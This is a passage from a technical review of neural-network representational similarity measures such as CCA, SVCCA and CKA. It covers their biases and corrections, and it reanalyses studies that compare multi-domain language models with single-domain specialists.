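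(Klabunde and colleagues mark PWCCA as sensitive even to the order of the units. The formula they give is a sum over all units, however, so their order can't matter.)

Any comparison of separately initialised networks must ignore the order of the units, because there is no reason to expect unit 17 to play the same role in both. Rotation and uniform scaling are also harmless in the sense that they preserve the relative distances between inputs. For example, the train and bus sentences are just as close after a rotation as before it.

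An invertible linear map can stretch one direction a hundredfold and shrink another almost to nothing, as long as it doesn't flatten any direction completely. The activations of two sentences that were close together may end up far apart, but the CCA score stays the same. CCA therefore doesn't depend on the basis, meaning the choice of axes in which to write the activations, even if the axes are skewed. CKA is more restrictive, because its score is unchanged only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

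There are reasons to want either behaviour. One argument for CCA is that a network's next layer usually begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix, and a different matrix could undo any invertible linear map. Two layers that differ by such a map could therefore support the same computation. Kornblith and colleagues reply that the map still affects training. In linear models, gradient descent learns first along the input directions with the most variance, so rescaling the directions changes what a network learns and how fast. They also found that networks trained from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions, which suggests that scale carries information.

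When $E$ and $C_t$ start from the same checkpoint, their units are initially matched, so even invariance to rotation is less justified. If fine-tuning rotated a layer's activations in $E$ but not in $C_t$, the later layers of $E$ would have to adapt, but CKA would show no difference between the two versions of the rotated layer.

### Why CCA needs more inputs than units

CCA's invariance causes a serious problem when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if $X$ and $Y$ both have rank $n$, any measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps must give them the same similarity to every third representation $Z$:

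$$s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)$$

With that many dimensions, a linear map can turn any arrangement of the $n$ inputs into any other, so the measure cannot distinguish between arrangements.

The three-sentence example shows this. Once the columns have mean zero, the third sentence's value follows from the other two. Only two independent patterns are then possible, and $E$'s two units can produce both, so CCA gives $E$ and the control a score of 1. A different control, with activations 1, −2 and 1, groups the train and contract sentences together and separates the bus sentence. CCA still gives 1, because some weighted sum of $E$'s units reproduces this pattern, but CKA drops from 0.95 to 0.47.

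With 500 translation prompts and the 4,096 units of a Llama 2 7B layer, plain CCA would give a score of 1 to $E$ and the translation specialist, to $E$ and the review specialist, and even to two networks with random weights, unless the activations were linearly dependent.

Truncation reduces this problem in SVCCA but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose SVCCA keeps 300 directions from each network's activations on 500 prompts. After centering, the activations span at most 499 dimensions, so the two sets of directions must share at least 300 + 300 − 499 = 101 dimensions. At least 101 of the 300 canonical correlations are therefore exactly 1, whatever the networks have learned. CKA doesn't break down in this way, but its usual estimate is biased. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) aims to correct this bias.

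### CKA as overlap weighted by variance

Rewriting linear CKA in terms of principal directions makes its relation to CCA clear. The singular value decomposition of $X$ gives unit vectors $u_i$, one for each principal direction, and their squared singular values $\lambda_i$. Each $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along that direction. Call the corresponding quantities for $Y$ $v_j$ and $\mu_j$. The two Gram matrices are then

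$$XX^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i u_i^\top, \qquad YY^\top = \sum_j \mu_j\, v_j v_j^\top .$$

Taking their inner product pairs every direction in $E$ with every direction in the control. Each pair contributes its squared overlap $\langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2$, multiplied by both variances. The directions within one network are orthogonal to each other, so the length of $XX^\top$ is simply $\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$. Putting these together gives

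$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\, \mu_j \, \langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}} .$$

The mean squared canonical correlation, a common variant of the CCA score, uses the same overlaps with no weights at all:

$$\frac{1}{p_1} \sum_{i,j} \langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2$$

Here $p_1$ is the width of the narrower layer. CCA counts a barely active direction as much as the strongest one, while CKA gives high-variance directions much more weight. If two networks share two principal directions, and the first direction has ten times the variance of the second in both networks, the first contributes a hundred times as much to the CKA score.

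### A strong feature and a weak one

Suppose $E$ has learned two uncorrelated features of its inputs. The easy feature, which might be the sentence's topic, has a variance of 100. The hard feature, which might be something that only translation requires, has a variance of 1. One control has learned only the easy feature, and another has learned only the hard one.

For CKA, the length of $E$'s Gram matrix is proportional to $\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2} \approx 100.005$. The easy-only control therefore scores $100/100.005$, or about 1.00, and the hard-only control scores $1/100.005$, or about 0.01. These scores are almost as far apart as possible, even though $E$ holds everything that each control has learned.

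Plain CCA gives both controls a score of 1, since each has one direction and $E$ contains a perfect match for it. SVCCA's scores depend on the cut-off. The easy feature holds $100/101$, or 99.01 per cent, of $E$'s variance, so the 99 per cent rule keeps it and drops the hard feature before CCA begins. The hard-only control therefore scores 0. If the researcher adds up singular values without squaring them, the easy feature's share is $10/11$, or 91 per cent, so SVCCA keeps both features and the hard-only control scores 1.

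A specialist that had learned only the hard feature would be unusual, because the topic of a sentence is useful in many tasks. It is more plausible that a translation specialist has both features but puts more emphasis on the hard one. The last column of this table gives the scores for a control with the variances swapped, so that the easy feature has 1 and the hard one 100:

| Measure | Easy-only control | Hard-only control | Both features, variances swapped |
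|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99 per cent of variance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Procrustes, as a cosine | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In the last column, the two networks contain the same information and differ only in how strongly they represent each feature, but CKA is almost as low as it would be if they had nothing in common. Procrustes gives higher scores because its nuclear norm weights matching directions by their standard deviations, while CKA weights them by their variances. This makes Procrustes about ten times more sensitive to the hard feature here, though its score of 0.10 is still low.

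Kornblith and colleagues also describe a measure between CCA and CKA that replaces each variance $\lambda$ with $\lambda/(\lambda + \kappa)$. Setting $\kappa$ to zero removes the weighting, and letting $\kappa$ grow without limit gives CKA. With $\kappa$ equal to the hard feature's variance, the easy-only control would score 0.89 and the hard-only control 0.45. The researchers preferred plain CKA for exploratory work because it doesn't require choosing $\kappa$, which changes what counts as similar.

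The case is worse for detecting task knowledge when $E$ lacks the feature that translation requires. Suppose the control has both features, with variances of 100 and 1, and $E$ has only the easy one. CKA and Procrustes are still 1.00 to two decimals. All three measures from the CCA family give 1, because these measures compare only as many directions as the narrower network has. A real layer has thousands of units and would not run out of directions so neatly, but CKA's failure does not depend on running out of directions.

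Comparing the directions one at a time can reveal the missing feature, which a single score can't. Kornblith and colleagues did this for pairs of CIFAR-10 networks by applying one network's Gram matrix to each of the other's principal directions and recording how much it stretched and rotated them. The networks had their strongest directions in common, but they shared far fewer directions than the layer had units. In the second-to-last layer they shared about ten, the number of classes in the dataset. If $E$'s Gram matrix were applied to the control's principal directions, the hard feature would appear as a direction that the matrix shrinks to zero.

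### Choosing a measure

CKA and SVCCA give the same score whichever network comes first, but whether $E$ holds what $C_t$ learned is a different question from whether $C_t$ holds what $E$ learned. Linear regression can be better for this because it treats the two networks differently. The researcher predicts the control's activations from $E$'s and records how much of the variance in the control's activations the prediction explains. In the two-feature example, $E$ predicts the hard-only control perfectly, while the hard-only control explains only 1 per cent of the variance in $E$. Regression still gives little weight to the control's weak directions. It can also fit any activations when there are more units than inputs, so the researcher has to test the prediction on new inputs.

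CKA or Procrustes distance is the natural choice for testing whether $E$ arranges the inputs as the specialist does, because the emphasis on each feature is part of the arrangement. That emphasis shouldn't matter much if the claim is that a linear readout could recover the specialist's information from $E$. CCA fits that claim better, provided that there are many more inputs than units.

Researchers often prefer CKA because of a test by Kornblith and colleagues, who trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer in one network, they checked whether each method scored the layer at the same depth in another network as the most similar. Linear CKA identified the matching layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for regression, 11.1 per cent for PWCCA and at most 15.1 per cent for SVCCA. Changing SVCCA's cut-off did not make it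 competitive.

The same paper also repeats the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, and this result matters more for models like Llama 2. Every measure did reasonably well. Activations were taken at four points within each sublayer. At the last point, after the sublayer's result has been added to its input, linear CKA scored 73.6 per cent, PWCCA 87.0 and the mean squared canonical correlation 95.2. At another point, CKA beat all three CCA-based methods. The results may differ from those of the first test because the Transformer comparison used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of units in a layer. CKA's large lead on convolutional networks is therefore a weak reason to prefer it for a language model, although it still has an advantage when there are few inputs.

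More recent benchmarks compare the measures with the networks' outputs. Klabunde and colleagues find this appealing because outputs have a clear meaning, and because two networks whose outputs differ greatly must also have different activations at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But activations can also differ when outputs don't, so a measure may be correct when it shows a difference between two networks with the same outputs.

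One such benchmark is ReSi, short for Representational Similarity. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandaita and Gerken (2026) used it to test several new measures based on CKA and on distance correlation, a related measure. Their version of the benchmark has 14 architectures trained on seven datasets, including language and vision tasks. They report the best results so far in several settings, including tests of how well the scores track differences in accuracy and outputs.

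A multi-scale version of CKA turns each centered Gram matrix into the transition probabilities of a random walk between inputs, then compares the probabilities after $t$ steps. The constant added to make the entries valid probabilities drops out when CKA centers the matrices. This leaves each Gram matrix raised to the power $t$, so a direction with variance $\lambda$ now has weight $\lambda^t$. With $t = 2$, the hard-only control's score would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001. This makes the measure a poor choice for finding a weak task feature, even if it does better on a benchmark of outputs.

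Another of their methods combines several layers of each network before comparing them. It produces one score per pair of networks, which may suit someone choosing between models, but without layer-by-layer scores it can't show where in the network a task's knowledge sits.

Tests based on matching layers or tracking outputs don't show whether a measure can detect that a multi-task model has learned a particular task. A closer test would use pairs of multi-task models, one trained on every task and one on every task except $t$, and count how often each measure rates the first as more similar to $C_t$. Until someone runs that test, researchers can compute both CKA and a CCA-based score on many inputs. If CKA is low and the CCA-based score is high, $E$ may contain the specialist's features at a different strength. Scores from different measures aren't directly comparable. Zhao used SVCCA for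 text domains and CKA for Llama 2, so a 0.6 in the first study doesn't indicate the same similarity as a 0.6 in the second.

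## Scores raised or lowered by sample size, inputs and outliers

Two networks with nothing in common can have a CKA close to 1 if the researcher compares them on too few inputs. The choice of inputs also affects the score. Some inputs resemble each other so strongly that almost any network preserves the resemblance, and a single unusual input can dominate the calculation. Researchers can at least partly correct for each of these problems.

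### More dimensions than inputs

Suppose two networks each have $d$ units, and their activations for $n$ inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so their true similarity is zero. A diagonal entry of either Gram matrix is the dot product of an input's activations with themselves, which is about $d$. An off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two different inputs' activations, which averages zero and has a typical size of $\sqrt d$.

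When CKA multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, the off-diagonal products are positive as often as negative and roughly cancel. The $n$ diagonal products are all positive and add up to about $nd^2$. Each matrix has a squared length of about $nd^2$ from its diagonal plus $n^2d$ from everything else, so

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{1}{1 + n/d} .$$

Centering barely affects this ratio. With few inputs, the diagonals dominate, so the score mostly reflects each input's similarity to itself in both networks.

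The middle column of this table gives the expected CKA of two unrelated networks with 4,096 units per layer, the width of Llama 2 7B:

| Inputs | 4,096 equally active directions | Effective dimension of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 40,960 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Real activations are usually less affected, because a few directions hold most of their variance. The participation ratio is one measure of how many directions matter. It is defined as $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. It equals $d$ when all directions have the same variance and approaches 1 when one dominates. Repeating the calculation with unequal variances gives the same formula with the participation ratio in place of $d$. The last column uses an invented participation ratio of 50.

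This bias can distort a layer-wise similarity profile even though every layer of Llama 2 has the same width. If the effective dimension rises with depth, the chance level rises too, and similarity scores may increase even if the two models share no more in later layers than in earlier ones.

The bias affects related networks as well. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that for two representations with a genuine shared signal, CKA still goes to 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed. In their example all directions have equal variance. If $b$ is the chance level $1/(1+n/d)$ and $s$ is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give, the expected score there is approximately

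$$b + (1-b)\,s .$$

With 500 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, a true CKA of 0.25 is measured as 0.92, only slightly higher than the 0.89 measured for unrelated networks. Differences between scores shrink to about 11 per cent of their true size, so a task-specific contrast of 0.28 would be measured as 0.03. Subtracting the other-task controls' scores removes the chance level common to all the scores, but it does not correct this shrinkage.

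The 2025 paper *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* may contain a real case of finite-sample bias. It compares the activations of the language model DeepSeek-V3 for English sentences with those for their Italian translations. When the researchers joined the activations of the last 20 tokens into one long vector, CKA was very high in the first layers, in complete contrast to two other measures. This joining multiplies the number of dimensions by 20, so finite-sample bias could explain the difference, but so could similarities between the texts themselves.

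The CCA family has a different bias. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the mean canonical correlation of unrelated representations peaked when the width was about equal to the number of inputs, and then fell. It probably fell because their average counts directions that the inputs cannot span as zero. SVCCA scores hardly changed with width, which they attribute to keeping a small, fixed number of directions. The 99 per cent rule does not fix this number, so it does not prevent the bias when the variance is spread over many directions.

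### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the bias, the standard correction removes it. The researcher sets the diagonal of each uncentered Gram matrix to zero, then centers the remaining entries with a formula that allows for the missing ones. For $i \neq j$,

$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{lj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l,m} K_{lm},$$

and $\tilde K_{ii}$ stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between $\tilde K$ and the corresponding matrix $\tilde L$ for the other network. It can range from −1 to 1, and unrelated networks score close to zero on average.

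*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* tested the correction on random numbers and on recordings of human brains. In the first test, the researchers compared a 1,024-by-1,024 random matrix with random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

For the second test, they compared two image networks with functional MRI recordings of three people who had seen the same 720 images. Standard CKA was only slightly higher for correctly matched images and brain responses than for shuffled ones, so most of the score did not depend on which image a person was looking at. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled responses and slightly positive for correctly matched ones. It also reproduced a pattern from earlier research, in which early visual areas resemble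 a network's lower layers and later areas resemble its higher layers. With magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, standard CKA gave positive scores but debiased CKA showed no match.

Debiasing adds almost no computing time, so there is little reason not to use it. But it works only for CKA, and debiased scores aren't comparable with published scores from the standard formula.

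Adding inputs also reduces the bias, whichever formula the researcher uses. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) reports that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. Many language tasks have far fewer than 10,000 test examples. If a researcher has 250 inputs for one task and 5,000 for another, the chance levels at 4,096 equally active dimensions are 0.94 and 0.45. She should at least use the same number of inputs for every task, even if that means discarding most of the larger set.

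### Calibration by shuffling

Shuffling can correct any similarity measure. The researcher keeps the rows of $X$ in place and randomly reorders the rows of $Y$, which pairs the translation specialist's activations for one sentence with $E$'s activations for another. This removes the correspondence between inputs but preserves each network's geometry, width and effective dimension. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times shows which scores arise by chance.

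Gröger and colleagues turn these scores into a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated representations exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. They then rescale the observed score:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{observed}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1. If $\tau$ is close to the chance level $b$, this correction undoes the shrinkage described above, and the observed 0.92 becomes roughly 0.25 again. In tests on synthetic data, scores for unrelated representations exceeded the threshold no more often than the intended 5 per cent of the time, and the results for CKA closely matched those of the debiased estimator.

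A researcher who looks for the best-matching layers also needs to correct for picking the highest of many scores. Even if all 1,024 scores for the layer pairs of Llama 2 7B arose by chance, the highest would be well above a typical one. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not correct for this. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the order of the inputs in one model's representations, using the same random order at every layer, then recompute the whole table of scores and record its maximum. They repeat this for many random orders and compare the real maximum with those from the shuffled data. A claim that translation knowledge "peaks" at some layer needs the same correction, because the researcher has picked the highest of 32 scores.

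Gröger and colleagues used this correction to retest the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The retest compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. When they instead measured similarity by how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared, the correlation stayed near 0.85 after calibration. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence in the overall geometry.

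*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure for all its measures, applying one random order to every layer and taking the maximum after shuffling. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this procedure may have removed the CKA trend. The chance level of a maximum over layers grows with effective dimension, so calibration lowers some models' scores more than others'. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, the calibrated CKA trend kept its original direction. They regard convergence on overall geometry as an open question.

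This result is a reason to choose the layer pairs before looking at the scores when comparing $E$ with a specialist. A researcher who does so might miss a computation that happens a few layers later in $E$ than in $C_t$. If she searches over layer pairs instead, she should report the calibrated maximum alongside the calibrated scores at matching depths.

Calibrating CKA takes a modest amount of computation. Shuffling does not change the lengths of the Gram matrices, so only the numerator needs recomputing, although 200 shuffles of 1,024 layer pairs still require 204,800 numerators per task. Calibration also requires the inputs to be interchangeable. If the English sentences come from a few long documents, sentences from the same document will resemble each other, and the researcher has to preserve that grouping, for example by shuffling only within each document.

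Shuffling within groups can also make the test stricter. If the researcher exchanges only sentences on the same topic, every shuffle preserves both models' separation of topics. A score well above the shuffled scores then shows that the models' representations share some structure besides topic. Ordinary shuffling can't show this because it removes any relation between the two models' activations. Even two networks with random weights can score well above that baseline if both preserve similarities between the inputs.

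### Similarities already present in the inputs

Two photographs of a white dog on grass have many similar pixels, so the first layer of almost any image network will give them similar activations. This makes the Gram matrices of different networks alike regardless of what the networks have learned. In an extreme example from *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two copies of a ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet photographs and separately added strong random noise to the weights of each. On 20 images, the first layers of the two noisy copies had a CKA of 0.99, while the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored 0.95.

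Their correction subtracts the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs predict. If $K^0$ contains the dot products between the inputs themselves, the corrected matrix for a layer is

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K^0, K\rangle_F}{\langle K^0, K^0\rangle_F} .$$

$\hat\alpha$ is an ordinary regression coefficient, fitted separately for each network and layer. Subtraction can leave a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix has, so the method removes them, rescales the remaining ones and computes CKA as usual. In the example, the scrambled pair fell from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher.

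Cui and colleagues also tested whether the correction helps tell trained networks from random ones. They compared the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and measured the proportion of these pairs that scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. The correction raised this proportion, averaged over the eight blocks, from 0.24 to 0.50 for CKA and from 0.02 to 0.25 for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, ordinary CKA detected none of the trained pairs and corrected CKA detected all of them. Neither version detected any in the last four blocks. The researchers think this is because the two datasets contain different classes of image.

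The size of the improvement depends on which random networks are used for comparison. In an earlier version of the paper, Cui and colleagues also used networks whose weights they had shuffled within each layer, which keeps the original spread of weights. With these networks, ordinary CKA already detected 41% of the pairs, and the correction raised this only to 51%.

The correction is harder to apply to a language model, because a sentence has no obvious equivalent of pixels. A researcher could compute $K^0$ from the average of each sentence's word embeddings. The last token's embedding alone wouldn't work if every prompt ends in the same punctuation mark, because all the inputs would then be identical. She could instead subtract the starting checkpoint's Gram matrix at the same layer, which would remove both the input similarities and any structure the checkpoint had already added to them.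 The remainder would be closer to what training added, but this variant needs testing before anyone relies on it.

The correction takes little computing time, adding 0.37 seconds per layer for two multilingual language models and 3,000 sentences. A more serious drawback is that it can remove task knowledge. Unfavourable film reviews share words such as "boring" and "awful", so input similarity partly overlaps with the sentiment that the model has to learn. Subtracting $K^0$ then removes some of the structure the researcher is looking for. The method also assumes that input similarity has a linear effect on the activations. Cui and colleagues found that more flexible models hardly improved the fit for ResNet-18, except slightly in the deeper layers.

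The task-specific contrast also reduces the effect of input similarity, but less directly. All controls process the same sentences, so similarities in the inputs raise their scores with $E$ by similar amounts, and the subtraction removes much of this increase. The contrast doesn't require choosing $K^0$, but it will be small wherever the inputs determine most of the geometry.

### Outliers and shifted groups

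One input can ruin an otherwise perfect match. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take a set of activations, make a copy, and move part of the copy a distance $c$ in some direction. Let $S$ be the inputs that stay in place, and $\rho$ their share of the total. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

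where $D$ is the participation ratio and all averages come from the centered original.

Moving one input far away is equivalent to moving all the others in the opposite direction, because centering removes any shift common to all inputs. The formula therefore covers a single outlier, with $\rho = 1/n$. For 500 inputs, a participation ratio of 50 and an outlier that originally had an average length, the limit is $\sqrt{50}/499$, or about 0.014, even though the two sets of activations agree perfectly on the other 499 inputs.

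An outlier can also raise the score. If the same input lies far from the rest in both networks, it dominates both Gram matrices, and CKA approaches 1 even if the networks represent all the other inputs differently. For example, researchers had noticed that the later layers of very wide or deep networks looked extremely similar to one another. According to Davari and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues traced this similarity in 2022 to a few dominant inputs with shared characteristics.

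Very large activations in a Transformer could have the same effect. If a unit's activation is huge but the same for every input, centering removes it. If it is huge only when the prompt ends in a particular token, the prompts that end in that token become outliers, perhaps in both $E$ and $C_t$ because both inherited the unit from the same checkpoint. The score would then mostly reflect how the prompts end.

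A researcher can detect outliers by calculating how much each input contributes to the CKA numerator. With 500 inputs, the average contribution is 0.2 per cent, so an input that contributes 30 per cent is a clear warning. She can then report the score with and without that input. Scaling every input's activations to length 1 limits the influence of any one input, as Shi and colleagues do before all their comparisons. But scaling discards any information carried by length, such as how strongly a feature is present. Nearest-neighbour overlap is also less sensitive to outliers because it doesn't measure how far away they are, but it doesn't measure the rest of the large-scale geometry either.

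None of these methods fully solves the problem when a whole group of inputs moves. Suppose $E$ and the review specialist arrange 500 reviews identically, except that $E$ places the favourable half much further from the unfavourable half. If the two halves originally differed along a direction with 10 per cent of the variance, and the participation ratio is 25, CKA approaches $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ as the gap widens. Yet the classifier that separates the reviews in the specialist can also separate them in $E$. Davari and colleagues prove that one can always choose a direction of movement for which the same boundary still works, with the same margin. The movement has no effect on a later layer whose weights are orthogonal to that direction.

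To check for this, the researcher can center the representations of favourable and unfavourable reviews separately before computing CKA. A much higher score would suggest that the distance between the groups caused most of the apparent difference. This check requires labels and removes the distinction that the task is about, so it is not a replacement for the original score.

### A different dataset, a different score

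Similarity depends on what the inputs are, even when there are enough of them and no outliers. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compares 64 vision models on 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, aircraft and medical scans. The CKA between two models changed from one dataset to another. Scores varied least for pairs with a very high or very low average and most for pairs in between.

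The ranking of model pairs was more stable than their scores. The researchers correlated the scores of all model pairs on one dataset with their scores on another, and across pairs of datasets the correlation averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124). Correlations were highest between datasets of varied everyday images, while scores on medical and aircraft images correlated poorly with those on most other datasets. Results were most consistent for models trained without labels and least consistent for models trained to predict labels. If the same is true of language models, scores for single-task models trained on labelled tasks may be particularly sensitive to the choice of inputs.

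This makes it hard to compare scores between tasks. Suppose $E$ scores 0.8 with the translation specialist on English sentences and 0.6 with the review specialist on film reviews. Both the specialist and the inputs have changed, so the researcher can't conclude that $E$ holds more translation knowledge than review knowledge. The reviews might produce lower scores for any two models. Running both specialists on the same texts would remove the difference in inputs, but at least one specialist would then be processing texts unlike its training data.

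It is usually better to keep each task's inputs and use the task-specific contrast, though the contrast may still vary with the choice of sentences. A researcher can measure this variation by repeating the comparison on two or three datasets for the same task, such as news articles, subtitles and legal documents for translation. If $E$ resembles the translation specialist more than the other controls on all of them, the result probably doesn't depend on one dataset. The models need no retraining, but the number of forward passes doubles or triples, and an unusual task may have no second dataset.

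## Models of mixed text domains and languages compared with specialists

After their 2022 study of text domains, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen worked with Bonnie Webber in 2023 to compare a multilingual model with single-language specialists. In both studies they trained the generalist and the specialists from scratch, so they knew exactly what data each model had seen. But some of their main results may depend on how many words they compared, because SVCCA is unreliable when a layer has nearly as many units as there are inputs.

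### Five categories of Amazon review

Zhao and colleagues trained BERT models to predict hidden words in Amazon reviews from the five largest product categories: books, clothing, electronics, home and kitchen, and films and television. They trained the mixed-domain model $E$ on 10,000 reviews from each category and each control on the 10,000 from a single category, starting all six models from the same random weights. They repeated this at five widths, from a tenth of BERT-base's 768 units per layer to the full 768, and with four amounts of data, from a tenth of the reviews to twice as many. The 20 combinations produced 120 models in total.

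They then ran 2,500 unseen reviews from one category through $E$ and that category's control, and computed SVCCA with one row per word. They focused on the embedding layer and the last of the 12 Transformer layers.

They also scored two groups of words separately. A Books-specific word, such as "autobiographical" or "publishers", appears in at least 20 book reviews and in no more than 10 reviews from the other four categories combined. A general word, such as "friend" or "mistake", appears in at least 20 reviews in each of the five categories. General words have an average frequency of 7,696, compared with 75 for Books-specific words, so the score for all words is nearly the same as the score for general words.

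Zhao's 2025 thesis gives the scores for every combination. These are the results with 10,000 reviews per category, along with $E$'s loss on unseen reviews:

| Model width | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of $E$ | 4.79 | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Books, embedding layer, all words | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Books, last layer, all words | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
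| Books, last layer, Books-specific words | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Clothing, embedding layer, Clothing-specific words | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Zhao and colleagues think the categories differ mainly in vocabulary. They suggest that similarity rises in the embedding layer because a wider $E$ can store more about each category's vocabulary there. In the last layer, where a word's vector also depends on its context, a wider $E$ is less similar to the specialist on general words but more similar on Books-specific ones. They conclude that larger mixed-domain models tend to "preserve a copy" of the specialists.

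The trends were broadly the same in how-to guides from the website WikiHow. For health guides, widening the models raised similarity from 0.65 to 0.85 at the embedding layer and lowered it from 0.56 to 0.34 at the last layer.

### The smallest models had barely learned

Nearly all of the drop in the last layer from 0.61 to 0.36 occurs between the smallest width and the next, so it does not appear to be a steady effect of capacity. The smallest $E$ had learned much less than the others. Its loss of 4.79 means it was as uncertain about a hidden word as if it were choosing between 120 equally likely words, compared with 16 for the next width and 11 for the full-size model.

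The smallest pair may score 0.61 because $E$ and its control started from identical weights and neither had changed much. From a quarter of the full width upwards, the score for all words falls only from 0.38 to 0.36, which is weak evidence that extra capacity makes $E$ diverge from the specialist. With a tenth of the data, all the models learned poorly, and the score falls more gradually, from 0.79 to 0.44, while the loss falls from 6.05 to 4.01.

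The trend for Books-specific words doesn't depend on the smallest models. Without them it is stronger, rising from 0.44 to 0.66.

### Too few domain-specific words

Clothing-specific words are an exception to this pattern. Their similarity at the embedding layer falls to 0.41 in the full-size models, while similarity for all words in clothing reviews rises to 0.82. At full width, the score for Clothing-specific words is 0.41 whether the models trained on 1,000 clothing reviews or 20,000.

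The likely cause is a shortage of distinct words. In the embedding layer a word has the same vector wherever it appears, so $k$ different words give at most $k$ different rows. When a layer has more than $k$ units, CCA can match about $k$ directions perfectly, whatever the models have learned. If the average counts the remaining directions as zero, the score is roughly $k$ divided by the number of units. The two widest models fit this explanation well:

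$$0.55 \times 576 \approx 317, \qquad 0.41 \times 768 \approx 315$$

Both results suggest that the test reviews contained about 315 different Clothing-specific words. The half-width model gives a similar figure, 303. If this is right, these scores measure the number of words rather than what the models learned about clothing.

The same shortage could produce the opposite error in the last layer, where each occurrence of a word has its own vector. For two unrelated networks that each have $d$ directions and are compared on $n$ word occurrences, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is

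$$\frac{d}{n-1}.$$

If the test reviews contained a hypothetical 2,000 occurrences of Books-specific words, the chance level would be 0.10 with 192 units and 0.38 with 768. At least part of the rise from 0.44 to 0.66 could therefore come from widening the networks without adding occurrences. SVCCA removes some directions first, but keeping 99 per cent of the variance may still leave hundreds.

Two other results suggest the same. Clothing, which seems to have the fewest specific words, has the highest last-layer score for them in the full-size models, 0.87. The full-size models also score 0.67 on Books-specific words with only a tenth of the data, when $E$'s loss was still 4.01. Shuffling the rows at each width would show how much of the rise is due to chance. The last-layer score doesn't rise for Electronics-specific words, where it is 0.56 in the smallest models and 0.55 in the largest.

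Zhao and colleagues also looked for the trend in the models' predictions. They hid a word and compared $E$'s five most likely replacements with the control's. For the Electronics-specific word "routers", the two lists shared one word at half width and two at full width. For the general word "apart", the number fell from four to one. Both examples fit their conclusion, but the four others in the paper's appendix show the opposite. The lists for "salad", which is specific to home and kitchen reviews, shared four words at half width and one at full width. For the general word "suggested", the overlap rose from one to four. Six examples are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

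### Do lower layers hold more about a domain?

After each epoch, Zhao and colleagues compared every layer of $E$ with the same layer of the control. The scores fell fastest in the later layers, and their ranking followed the layer order almost perfectly throughout training. The researchers took this as evidence that $E$ stores more domain-specific information in its lower layers.

Another explanation is that the lower layers moved less from their shared starting weights. The effect of training data supports this. At full width, the Books score at the embedding layer is 0.92 with a tenth of the usual data and 0.77 with twice the usual amount. The model trained on less data has the higher score but also the higher loss (4.01, compared with 2.16), so its higher score doesn't indicate more knowledge of books.

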